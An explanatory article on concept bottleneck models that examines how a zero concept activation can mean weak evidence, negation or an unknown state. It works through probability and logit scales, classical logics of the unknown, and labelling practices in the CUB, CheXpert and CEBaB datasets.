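# Absent, negated and unknown concepts in concept-based models, and why a zero activation is ambiguous

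## Concept-based models and the three meanings of a zero

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions using properties a person can name and check in the input. These properties are called concepts, such as "has a red breast" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an X-ray of a knee. For every input, the model computes one number per concept, called the concept activation. People can read these numbers to understand why the model chose a particular label, which is much easier than reading the millions of unnamed quantities inside an ordinary neural network. Most work so far concerns images, but versions also exist for text, video, tables and time series.

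The best-known type is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts the label from the concept activations alone. Classifiers for faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but they lost ground to neural networks that predicted the label directly from pixels and made fewer mistakes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks, and others quickly adopted it. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 such works, includes two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

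### How a concept bottleneck model works

A classifier for photographs of places might have labels such as "living room", "bedroom" and "patio", and two concepts, "couch" and "outdoors". Models used in practice have from ten to several thousand concepts, but two are enough to show why a zero activation is ambiguous.

The concept encoder, written $g$, takes the photograph $x$ and returns the concept activations, for instance 0.9 for "couch" and 0 for "outdoors". The label predictor, written $f$, takes those two numbers and returns the label $y$. The whole model is the composition

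$$y = f(g(x)).$$

The encoder is usually a deep network whose internal computations people can't follow. The label predictor is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept's activation by a weight and adds the results. A person can therefore see which concepts raised the score for "living room" and which lowered it.

Training needs examples with two kinds of label. Each example is a triple $(x, c, y)$: the photograph, a list of concept labels $c$ (normally 1 for present and 0 for absent), and the correct final label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training the encoder learns to predict $c$ from $x$, the label predictor learns to predict $y$ from the true $c$, and the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's own output, errors included. Joint training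 fits both at once, by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the label, $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the label.

Under all three schemes, the encoder learns when to output zero from the zeros in $c$. If a 0 in the training labels sometimes meant "absent" and sometimes meant "nobody looked", a zero activation is ambiguous in the same way. Joint training can also cause concept leakage, where activations carry more information than their names suggest. The label predictor may then use the difference between 0.01 and 0.04 for "outdoors", even though that difference means nothing to a person reading the activations.

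When the concepts are good, the bottleneck loses little accuracy. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model graded arthritis slightly better than a network without concepts (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Annotation is the larger problem. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that a task with $m$ concepts multiplies the cost of labelling by $m$, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the need for concept labels on every image as the design's first drawback. Many recent models therefore get their concept labels from other AI models,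 which is cheaper but adds another source of doubtful zeros.

In return, a CBM offers intervention as well as an explanation. A person can replace a wrong concept activation with another value and recompute the label without retraining the model. The label predictor then receives the person's values for the set $S$ of corrected concepts and the encoder's values for the rest. In an illustration from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly gives "bed" an activation of 0.8 in a picture of a living room. When the user sets it to 0.0, the label changes to "living room". Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays and found that fixing just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They also stress that an intervention acts on a value inside the model. Setting "bed" to zero therefore tests only how the prediction responds, without changing what is in the room.

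### Three states, one number

In the "bed" example the zero is harmless, because the user can see the whole room and there is no bed in it. Now suppose the encoder outputs 0, or close to 0, for "outdoors". Under the heading "Concept Absence" in their survey, Knab and colleagues argue that in many CBMs this one value can mean three different things.

The input may support the concept slightly, but not enough to call it present. For example, a photograph of a couch in a glazed sunroom, with daylight and plants on every side, gives some evidence for the concept "outdoors", though most people would say it was taken inside.

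A concept is negated when there is evidence against it. For example, if a photograph shows four walls, a ceiling and a lit lamp, a person can correctly label it "not outdoors".

The concept may also be unknown. The photograph is a close-up of two cushions and an armrest, cropped so tightly that nothing in it indicates whether the couch is in a living room or on a covered porch.

The sunroom and the walled room differ in the direction of the evidence, while the cushions provide hardly any evidence either way. Direction and amount are separate quantities, and a single number has difficulty representing both. The survey describes the weak case a little loosely, once as slight support for the concept and once as a scene that is "unlikely to be outdoors", which leans towards negation. The boundary between weak evidence and negation is probably blurred in practice, but both should be distinct from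 "unknown", because a user would accept the model's answer in the first two cases and get another photograph in the third.

The usual convention for activations between 0 and 1 does not fully resolve this ambiguity. Elsewhere in the same survey, Knab and colleagues describe that convention, under which values near 0 indicate absence, values near 1 presence, and values in between uncertainty or partial presence. A zero would then mean "absent", and the close-up of the cushions would get something like 0.5. But a sunroom that is half outdoors could get a similar value, so the middle of the scale would not distinguish partial presence from a lack of evidence. The encoder also follows the convention only as far as its training labels do, which is not very far where annotators or programs wrote 0 for everything they did not mark as present.

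A similar ambiguity arises in text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built CBMs on top of language models, where activations can fall below zero. They noted that a negative activation could mean that a text lacks the concept or that it expresses the concept's opposite. For the concept "amazing flavors" in restaurant reviews, a negative activation could come from a review that discusses only the parking or from one that calls the food bland. They therefore set every negative activation to zero before passing it to the label predictor. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) do the same for images in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* and give the same reason. This removes the ambiguous negative values and spares the user some misleading explanations, but the parking review and the bland-food review now both get a zero, so the model's output no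 longer distinguishes them.

### What goes wrong

Knab and colleagues draw two harms from the merger. One concerns explanation. Someone who asks why the model chose "living room" over "patio" is asking for a contrastive explanation, one that accounts for a label against a particular alternative. The couch does not settle the matter, since patios have couches too. A good answer would be that this is a living room because it has a couch and is not outdoors, and the second half of that answer needs a negated concept. If the zero for "outdoors" could equally have come from the cropped cushions, the model's output does not license the words "not outdoors". (How a label predictor would add up such an explanation is a matter for later.)

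Some existing CBMs do print negations in their explanations. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which introduced a CBM trained with the help of a vision-language model, follows an earlier system, Label-free CBM, in normalising the concept scores and printing "NOT" before any concept whose score is negative. On CUB, counting the five most influential concepts for each bird, such negations made up 6,687 of 28,950 reasons (23.10%) for Label-free CBM and 162 (0.56%) for VLG-CBM. The paper interprets a negative score as a sign that the concept does not appear in the image. But a red breast hidden behind a branch does not appear in the image either, so "NOT red breast" could be printed both for a bird with a yellow breast and for one whose red breast is hidden, although it is true only of the yellow-breasted bird.

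The ambiguity also harms intervention. A user who sets "outdoors" to zero may mean that the concept is absent, because they have spotted the ceiling, or that it is unknown, so that the model stops relying on a guess. The model receives the same number in both cases and returns the same label. For this point Knab and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much damage the confusion can do. Shin, Jo and colleagues used only CUB photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so an intervention should have had nothing to fix. They then intervened following the common practice of using zero for any concept an annotator was unsure about. The classification error rose with each further intervention and ended more than seven times as high as with no intervention.

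Their example is the Black Tern, a bird with black wings. When the wings are out of view in a photograph, the user intervenes by setting "wing color: black" to zero. The concept labels in this version of CUB come from a majority vote within each species, so every Black Tern in the training data has a 1 for black wings, whether or not they are visible. The label predictor has learned this pattern, so it treats the zero as if the wings were not black and counts it as evidence for another species, when the user only meant that the wings were not visible. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem in their own bird experiments by replacing a concept only where the dataset marked it as visible. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves users no way to intervene on a concept that the encoder has guessed at.

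The effect is this large partly because CUB's labels are uniform within a species, so a single wrong concept can do a lot of harm. The same mistake might do less harm on a dataset with more varied labels. But the encoder had made no concept errors on these inputs, and the harm came entirely from the meaning of the zero.

### Uncertainty, and two ways of not knowing

One option is to leave the activations unchanged and attach a measure of confidence to each. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from its own limited knowledge, could capture some of what is missing. But they think the concept representation itself should include a notion of absence, which would better distinguish absence, negation and uncertainty. They describe concept embedding models, which learn a separate representation for a concept's absence,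 as a step in that direction, but say the issue is otherwise largely unexplored.

Epistemic uncertainty may also not be enough for a reason the survey does not discuss. It is the kind of uncertainty that more training data can reduce, but no amount of training data will reveal what lies beyond the edge of a cropped photograph. That uncertainty comes from the input and is usually called aleatoric. An estimate would have to track both kinds for each concept, and work on separating them in CBMs has begun, as in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). Even with a good estimate of both, the user would not know whether a confident zero means that the concept is negated or only that the support for it is slight.

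A concept can be unknown for two reasons that are easy to confuse: the input does not show it, as with the tern's hidden wing, or the input shows it but nobody recorded it. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that CBM researchers use most, based on 123 papers, and marked five of them as having unrecorded concept values. Their two examples illustrate one reason each: CUB has an entry for "not visible", and CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, has one for "not mentioned".

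Automatic labelling produces many zeros of the unrecorded kind. Shi and colleagues obtained their concept labels from an object detector, but they checked each training image only for concepts associated with its class and labelled every other concept 0. In the running example, the detector might be used to check pictures of living rooms for couches and lamps but not for "outdoors", and all those pictures would be labelled "not outdoors" without any check. When people reviewed a sample of the unchecked concepts to which the trained model gave high activations, they judged 72.9% of them to be present in the image. The share among all unchecked concepts is surely much lower, since the sample was limited to those with high activations, but the result was enough for Shi and colleagues to recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown in training.

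The two sources need different fixes. Annotators can later add labels that nobody recorded, and training can skip those entries in the meantime. More annotation cannot help when a wing is hidden. The model will also encounter hidden wings after training, so it needs an output that a person can read as "cannot tell".

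## Working out what zero means on the scale a model uses

Interpreting a zero requires knowing which scale it is on. Not every model restricts activations to the range from 0 to 1, and Knab and colleagues note that an activation can in principle take any real value. Some encoders output a probability. Others output the raw score that a later step would turn into a probability, a distance from a dividing line, or either of these with negative values set to zero. Zero can occur on all these scales, and it means something different on each.

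### Zero on five scales

In the formulas below, $c = 1$ means the concept is present, $c = 0$ means it is absent, and $x$ is the photograph.

On the most familiar scale, the probability $p = P(c=1 \mid x)$, a zero means the concept is certainly absent and no further evidence could change that. Encoders hardly ever produce a true zero, because they usually compute probabilities with the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A printed "0.00" is therefore normally a small number that has been rounded. Both 0.004 and 0.000004 appear as 0.00, although the odds on the concept differ by a factor of about a thousand.

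The raw score before the sigmoid is the logit, or log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A logit of 0 means $p = 0.5$, or even odds that the concept is present. A confident prediction of absence is a large negative logit. Readers used to probabilities may misread a logit of 0 as "absent", because a probability of 0 does mean that.

The log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ln\frac{P(x \mid c=1)}{P(x \mid c=0)},$$

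compares how probable the photograph is if the concept is present with how probable it is if the concept is absent. At zero the two are equal, so the photograph gives no evidence about the concept. Encoders trained in the usual way don't output this number, but a subtraction recovers it from the logit, as the example below shows.

A linear concept detector measures signed distance from a boundary. If $h$ is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent the photograph, the boundary is where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, and the signed distance from it is $(w \cdot h + b)/\lVert w \rVert$. Concept activation vectors, which researchers use to look for concepts in trained networks, are directions $w$ of this kind.

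A distance of zero puts the photograph on the boundary, but what that means depends on the examples used to fit the boundary. In logistic regression, a standard method, $w \cdot h + b$ is the logit, so the boundary marks even odds for the mix of examples in the training set. If only 5% of those were outdoors, a photograph needs strong evidence for "outdoors" to reach the boundary. With equal numbers of outdoor and indoor pictures, the odds are even before the photograph is considered, so a distance of zero means no net evidence either way. Leaving out the offset $b$ also moves the zero. Cosine similarity, the score many vision-language models use to compare an image with a phrase, has the same problem.

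The last of the five scales comes from the rectified linear unit, $\operatorname{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which replaces every negative number with zero. Sun and colleagues clip their activations this way, and so do Shi and colleagues. A zero then means that the number was zero or negative before clipping, so its interpretation depends on what that number measured. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves that a network can contain a unit that one concept switches on and another suppresses, so a zero inside a network may even be due to the second concept's presence.

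### The same threshold, three different photographs

Bayes' rule connects these scales. In its odds form it is

$$\frac{P(c=1 \mid x)}{P(c=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(c=1)}{P(c=0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid c=1)}{P(x \mid c=0)}.$$

The odds after seeing the photograph equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the encoder's logit is the base rate's logit plus the log-likelihood ratio.

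Suppose 5% of the photographs in a dataset were taken outdoors. Before looking at a photograph, the odds that it was taken outdoors are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19, and their natural logarithm is −2.94. The glazed sunroom from the previous section gives slight support for "outdoors", with a likelihood ratio of, say, 2. The close-up of the cushions gives no information, so its ratio is 1. The room with four walls and a ceiling is strong evidence against the concept, with a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying the initial odds by the sunroom's ratio gives odds of 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

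| Photograph | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "outdoors" | Logit | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunroom | 2 | 9.5% | −2.25 | 0.69 |
| Cushions | 1 | 5% | −2.94 | 0 |
| Walled room | 0.01 | 0.05% | −7.55 | −4.61 |

All three probabilities are below 0.5, so a model with the usual threshold records "outdoors" as absent in all three cases. Clipping the logits at zero has the same effect, because all three are negative. Clipping the log-likelihood ratios would lose less information, because the sunroom would keep its 0.69, although the cushions and the walled room would both get zero.

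A low probability is therefore informative only when compared with the base rate. An activation of 0.05 for the cushions equals the base rate, so it gives no evidence either way, even though it looks like a fairly confident "no". The sunroom's 9.5% is nearly double the base rate, so it supports the concept. In a dataset where 30% of the pictures are outdoors, the same 9.5% would be evidence against the concept, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.25.

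A builder can make the comparison easy by printing the base rate beside each activation, or by subtracting the base rate's logit from the encoder's. This works only if the encoder is calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the photographs to which it gives a probability of 10% show the concept. The builder also has to calculate the base rate from the training data, counting any zeros that annotators wrote for concepts they never checked.

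Ignoring the base rate can also make an intervention have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a user wants to mark "outdoors" as absent and sets its logit to 0. For the cushions, this raises the concept's probability from 5% to 50%, as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 would.

### Evidence that cancels out

The log-likelihood ratio distinguishes the three cases in the table, but a value of zero is still ambiguous. The ratio is slightly positive for weak evidence, zero for the unknown concept and strongly negative for the negated one. Because it measures the balance of evidence for and against a concept, it can be zero either when there is no evidence or when the evidence on each side is equally strong.

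Suppose a photograph shows a couch on a covered terrace. The garden beyond the railing is 20 times as probable if the concept "outdoors" is present, and the ceiling, rug and lamp are 20 times as probable if it is absent. If the two clues are independent given whether the concept is present, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up to zero: $\ln 20 + \ln(1/20) = 3.00 - 3.00 = 0$. The terrace gets the same zero as the cushions, although it contains strong evidence both for and against "outdoors" and the picture of the cushions contains none. A user should also respond to them differently, because a wider photograph would probably settle the matter for the cushions, whereas for the terrace somebody has to decide what "outdoors" should cover.

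Recording both the direction and the amount of evidence in a form that a person or a linear label predictor can readily use therefore takes at least two numbers. For example, the terrace would get 3 for and 3 against, and the cushions 0 and 0. Some CBMs already output a probability distribution for each concept, and its spread can serve as a second number. Subjective logic, discussed later, has a separate quantity for missing evidence.

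### Taking what is not proved as false

Database researchers met the same ambiguity in the 1970s, when they had to decide what a missing entry means. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the two possible policies. Under the open-world assumption, a program gives only the answers it can prove from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, it assumes a fact is false if it can't prove it true. In Reiter's airline example, a person who finds no entry connecting Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them.

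The same report illustrates the trade-off with a smaller example, a database of four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. According to these facts, teachers *a* and *b* teach student *B*. If someone asks who does not teach *B*, an open-world program returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts. To get the expected answer, *c* and *d*, somebody would have to enter the missing pairs as explicit negatives. There are eight of them even here, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world assumption avoids this work by treating every missing pair as a negative, but Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If nobody knows whether *a* teaches *C*, the missing pair cannot be read as "no".

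An airline can treat any flight it hasn't listed as nonexistent because it knows all its own flights. CBM training labels often treat unlisted concepts as absent in the same way, but without complete knowledge. Shi and colleagues, for example, gave a 0 to every concept their object detector had not looked for. When they instead left those entries out of the training loss, the average image had 106 more unchecked concepts with activations above 0.5. Some of these may be false alarms, but the low values they replaced came from the labelling policy, not from the images.

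The assumption can also contradict the data. Suppose a database contains only the statement "$P(a)$ or $P(b)$". A program can prove neither half, so it takes both to be false, which makes the statement false. The same problem would arise with the cushions in a model that has separate concepts for "indoors" and "outdoors". The couch has to be in one or the other, but the picture doesn't show which, so a closed-world labeller writes 0 for both. Reiter proved that the contradiction can't arise in consistent Horn databases, where each statement has at most one positive part. Airline timetables meet that condition, but his proof doesn't cover a rule that at least one of two concepts must be present, because that rule has two positive parts.

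Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, turned the idea into a rule that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that the rule yields only conclusions that follow from a "completed" database, which treats its stated conditions as the only ones. If the database has the rules "outdoors if there is sky" and "outdoors if there is grass", the completed version adds that nothing else makes a scene outdoors. Both rules fail for the cushions, so the program infers "not outdoors". The added clause is wrong, because a couch can be outdoors with neither sky nor grass in the frame. Without that clause, the failed search supports only "not known to be outdoors".

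### Logics with a value for unknown

The alternative is to give ignorance its own value. *Introduction to Metamathematics* (Kleene, 1952) adds a third value to "true" and "false". It first means "undefined", because some computations never return an answer, but Kleene also lets it mean "unknown whether true or false" relative to a fixed state of knowledge.

Kleene's tables for "and", "or" and "not" obey a condition called regularity, which means that a compound statement with an unknown part can count as true or false only if the result would be the same whether that part were true or false. For example, "X and Y" is false whenever X is false, because Y can't change the result. The Open Logic Project explains this with two procedures that run in parallel. Once one returns "false", the program can stop without waiting for the other.

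Suppose a label predictor uses the rule "living room if there is a couch and it is not outdoors". For the walled room with a couch, the rule gives "true". For the cushions, "outdoors" is unknown, so "not outdoors" and "living room" are unknown too. A picture that certainly contains no couch gets "false" even if nobody can tell where it was taken, so an unknown concept doesn't always make the label unknown. With negation as failure, the predictor would label the cushions a living room and have to retract that label if a wider photograph showed a garden, whereas Kleene's tables never require such a retraction.

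The tables can give "unknown" even when the answer is certain. "Outdoors or not outdoors" must be true of the cushions, but it comes out as unknown because the tables use only the values of the parts, not how the parts are related. In a model with many related concepts, "unknown" could spread further than it should.

Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, also from the 1970s, adds a value for conflict. Belnap imagined a question-answering computer whose informants may contradict one another. The value of a statement is the set of answers they have given: only "true", only "false", both, or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* describes two ways to order such values, by truth and by amount of information. "Neither" and "both" are halfway between false and true when ordered by truth, but at opposite ends when ordered by information. The cushions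 and the terrace have these two values, and a single balance of evidence could not tell them apart.

Four values are enough only if informants answer just "true" or "false". If they may also answer "neither" or "both", a computer that collects their reports needs sixteen values to keep every combination distinct. Annotation projects face a smaller version of this problem. If one annotator marks a bird's wings as black and another marks them as not visible, storing "black" loses the second annotator's report. Some logicians have also proposed a fifth value for what cannot be known, separate from what nobody knows yet. This roughly matches the difference between a hidden wing and an unrecorded one.

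Kleene's and Belnap's logics distinguish negated concepts from unknown ones, but neither has the graded scale needed to represent weak evidence. The sunroom's slight support for "outdoors" has to count either as "true" or as no information.

### When silence is evidence of absence

When a concept detector doesn't fire, that sometimes justifies concluding that the concept is absent. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses the term "Probabilistic View" for the position that absence of evidence justifies such a conclusion when finding evidence is highly expected. Here, that condition means the detector would probably have fired if the concept had been present.

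Bayes' rule makes the condition exact. Let $d$ be the probability that the detector fires when the concept is present and $f$ the probability that it fires when the concept is absent. The likelihood ratio of its silence is

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

With $d = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$, the ratio is about 0.01, so a zero is as strong evidence against the concept as the walled room. If the detector finds only half the outdoor pictures, the ratio is about 0.51, and a zero lowers the probability that a picture is outdoors from a base rate of 5% to only 2.6%. If $d$ is no higher than $f$, a zero is not evidence of absence.

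Silence is some evidence of absence whenever $d$ exceeds $f$. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, derives this from the rule that the probability of a hypothesis before an observation is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. If a positive result would raise the probability, a negative one must lower it, though perhaps by very little. Its example is a gap in the fossil record, which is only weak evidence against a species having existed because few organisms leave fossils.

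For a concept model, $d$ is hard to use because it varies from one photograph to the next. Suppose a detector for black wings fires on 99% of the black wings that are in view and on 1% of all other photographs, and that the wings are out of view in 30% of the pictures of black-winged birds. Its average detection rate on those birds is then about 70%, and the likelihood ratio when it doesn't fire is about 0.31. That figure is wrong for every photograph, because the ratio should be 0.01 if the wings are in full view and 1 if they are hidden. A detection rate averaged over a test set therefore can't determine what a particular zero means. A person or another part of the model has to establish whether the wings would have been visible.

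Brewer objects that the Probabilistic View does not fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence although they seldom had much reason to expect any. Brewer argues that these appeals are justified because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That may well be right for a geologist, who can go on to investigate. A classifier that prints "not outdoors" does not investigate further, so the Probabilistic View's stricter condition suits its output better. A person who gets a zero from a poor detector can still treat it as a reason to look again.

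The table shows what a zero means on each scale and which states can produce it. Clipping has two rows because its effect depends on which number the model clips.

| Scale | Meaning of zero | States it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Certain absence; in practice, a small value after rounding | Near zero, all three states if the concept is rare |
| Logit | Even odds | Support for a rare concept, no information at a 50% base rate, evidence against a common concept |
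| Log-likelihood ratio | No net evidence | Unknown and conflicting evidence |
| Signed distance from a boundary | On the boundary | As for the logit if the training examples kept the natural base rate; as for the log-likelihood ratio if they were balanced |
| Logit clipped by a ReLU | Even odds or less | Weak evidence, negated and unknown, if the concept is rare |
| Log-likelihood ratio clipped by a ReLU | No net support | Negated, unknown and conflicting evidence |

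## Labelling absent, not visible and not asked as different things

A better scale does not help if an encoder's training labels already use 0 for several states. Much of the ambiguity comes from these labels. Often the annotators recorded whether a concept was absent or hidden, but a preprocessing script removed the distinction before training.

### Birds: four levels of certainty become one bit

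*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated the photographs in CUB. Workers answered 28 questions per photograph, such as the colour of the belly, and the dataset stores the answers as 312 yes-or-no attributes. The dataset's README lists separate fields for whether an attribute is present and how certain the worker was, with certainty recorded as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The raw files therefore distinguish a negated concept (a 0 marked "definitely") from an unknown one (a 0 marked "not visible") and from something close to weak evidence (a 1 marked "guessing").

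Koh and colleagues replaced these records with each species' majority vote, as in the Black Tern's labels, which leaves one bit per species and concept. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Voting made sense because each annotation came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous, a reddish brown. Shin and colleagues followed the same procedure and note that it improves performance. But voting can produce false zeros. If 45% of workers call a species' belly red and 40% call it rufous, neither colour has a majority, and every bird of that species gets a 0 for both.

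*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-level labels with the workers' original annotations and finds that they agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations marked "definitely" raises agreement to just 84% and discards almost half the pairs, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. In roughly 65% of the disagreements, or about 12% of all pairs, the worker marked the attribute as present but the species label is 0. Some of these are workers' mistakes, but others are birds whose sex or plumage is in the minority for their species. In the other disagreements, the species label is 1 but the worker did not mark the attribute, often because the part is out of view.

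Species-level labels reward an encoder for recognising the species and filling in its typical features. An encoder that reported only what is visible would match these labels on about 82% of pairs, so a much higher concept accuracy suggests that the encoder is inferring features that are not visible. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept activation from a small patch of the photograph. After training on species-level labels, the patch for a body concept was near the right part of the bird in only 18% of cases, compared with 46% after training on per-image labels. The species-level model often used the head instead. An encoder trained on species-level labels can give "black wings" a high activation when the wings are hidden, and it cannot learn to output "not visible" because its training labels never include it.

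Koh and colleagues used the visibility records when they simulated interventions, and said they aimed to avoid intervening on hidden concepts. According to their appendix, however, they set the corrected value of every hidden concept to 0, whatever the species label. The simulated user therefore marked a hidden black wing as not black instead of skipping it. Shin and colleagues later measured the damage caused by this practice.

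Converting certainty into a probability loses information too. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a program for loading the dataset, has an option to do this and then draw the training labels at random. "Not visible" and "guessing" both become 0.5, so an unknown concept can't be distinguished from a weakly supported one. The default table also uses the same values for attributes marked absent as for those marked present, although, according to a comment in the code, they should be flipped. As a result, an attribute that a worker marked as definitely absent gets a probability of 1. The option is off by default, and anyone who switches it on needs to supply a corrected table.

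### X-rays: hedged, denied or not mentioned

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) labelled the training X-rays in *CheXpert* with a rule-based program they wrote, which searches the summary of each radiologist's report for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The program labels an observation positive if any mention affirms it, uncertain if no mention affirms it but at least one is hedged, and negative if every mention denies it. If the summary doesn't mention the observation, the program leaves the label blank.

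Irvin and colleagues seem to have counted blanks as negatives, because their published counts of positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to 187,641 for each of the 14 observations. This makes 89% of the pneumonia labels negative, and we can't tell from that figure how many radiologists had ruled pneumonia out and how many hadn't mentioned it.

They did study the uncertain labels, training models under five policies for handling them. The table gives the results for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher activation than one without it.

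| Policy for "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the loss | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Label it 0 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Label it 1 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Use an earlier model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Make it a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No policy is best for every finding, which Irvin and colleagues attribute to radiologists meaning different things when they hedge. "Possible atelectasis" usually means that atelectasis is the most likely finding, so labelling it 1 works well. Uncertain cases of cardiomegaly are mostly borderline, and a model needs to see such cases in training. Leaving them out gave the worst result. Radiologists also often write that a finding may be atelectasis or consolidation. The program then marks both as uncertain, but the panel that reviewed the images often settled on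 atelectasis. A single "uncertain" label therefore covers probable presence, borderline presence and a choice between two concepts.

The evidence is fairly thin, since the comparison used only 200 patients. The gap between the best and worst policy was statistically significant for two conditions, atelectasis and cardiomegaly. AUC also measures only how a model ranks X-rays, so two models with equal scores could differ in what an activation near zero means.

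Later work on CBMs did not always keep the distinction. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) maps both "uncertain" and "negative" labels in CheXpert to 0. CheXpert has 29,377 uncertain labels for atelectasis and 29,333 positive ones, so this mapping marks about half of the suspected or confirmed cases as absent. The same paper predicts "No Finding" from the other 13 observations, but CheXpert sets "No Finding" to 1 only if no disease is positive or uncertain. An X-ray with possible pneumonia and nothing else therefore has the same all-zero concept labels as a healthy one but the opposite final label, so no label predictor can get both right from those concepts.

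### Reviews: what "can't tell" is worth in stars

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) let annotators answer "can't tell" as well as positive or negative. They had people rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect and keeping the rest the same, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five workers then labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text, and a label counted if at least three agreed. "Can't tell" was the majority label for noise in 5,883 of 9,541 texts (62%), and even for food in 19%.

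Workers also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. When a rewrite removed a complaint about the food and left the food unmentioned, the rating rose by 1.37 stars on average. Removing praise for the food lowered it by 1.02 stars. If a concept such as "good food" were coded 0 for both "negative" and "unknown", a label predictor would receive the same value for reviews whose ratings differ by more than a star on average.

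Annotators can apply the third label reliably, at least to short texts. In 99% of the rewrites, the majority label matched the one the writer intended. But the writers were trying to make the answer clear, so this was easier than labelling ordinary reviews, which will contain more borderline cases.

### Concepts nobody asked about

CEBaB's annotators considered every aspect and could answer "can't tell". Other datasets, such as the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, contain zeros for questions that nobody asked. Radiologists assessed most of the clinical concepts only for patients who had at some point reached arthritis grade 2 or higher in at least one knee. Following an earlier analysis, Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. Most knees with grade 0 then had the same concept values as those with grade 1, so they merged the two grades, which reduced the original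 0 to 4 scale to 0 to 3.

Automatic labelling does this on a much larger scale. Shi and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts for each class, and their detector checked each image only for the concepts on its class's list. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the full vocabulary has 892 concepts and each class's list has about 17 of them. Roughly 98% of an image's concept labels are therefore zeros for concepts the detector never checked.

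Their human audit covered 151 images and 453 concept-image pairs. People judged the concept present in 90.7% of the detector's positives, compared with the 72.9% already reported for unqueried concepts with high activations.

### What the false zeros do, and how masking removes them

The effect of such zeros on an encoder is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose annotators check a concept on a random fraction $q$ of the images and the dataset records a 0 for all the others. A label of 1 then requires both that the concept is present and that somebody checked, so

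$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = q \cdot P(c=1 \mid x).$$

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for concept labels, is lowest on average when the encoder's output equals the left-hand side. If $q$ is one half, a perfectly fitted encoder therefore outputs 0.5 for a concept that is plainly present. More training data will not change this, because the encoder already predicts the recorded labels correctly. The 0.5 measures how often annotators checked, but a reader who follows the usual convention will take it as uncertainty about the image.

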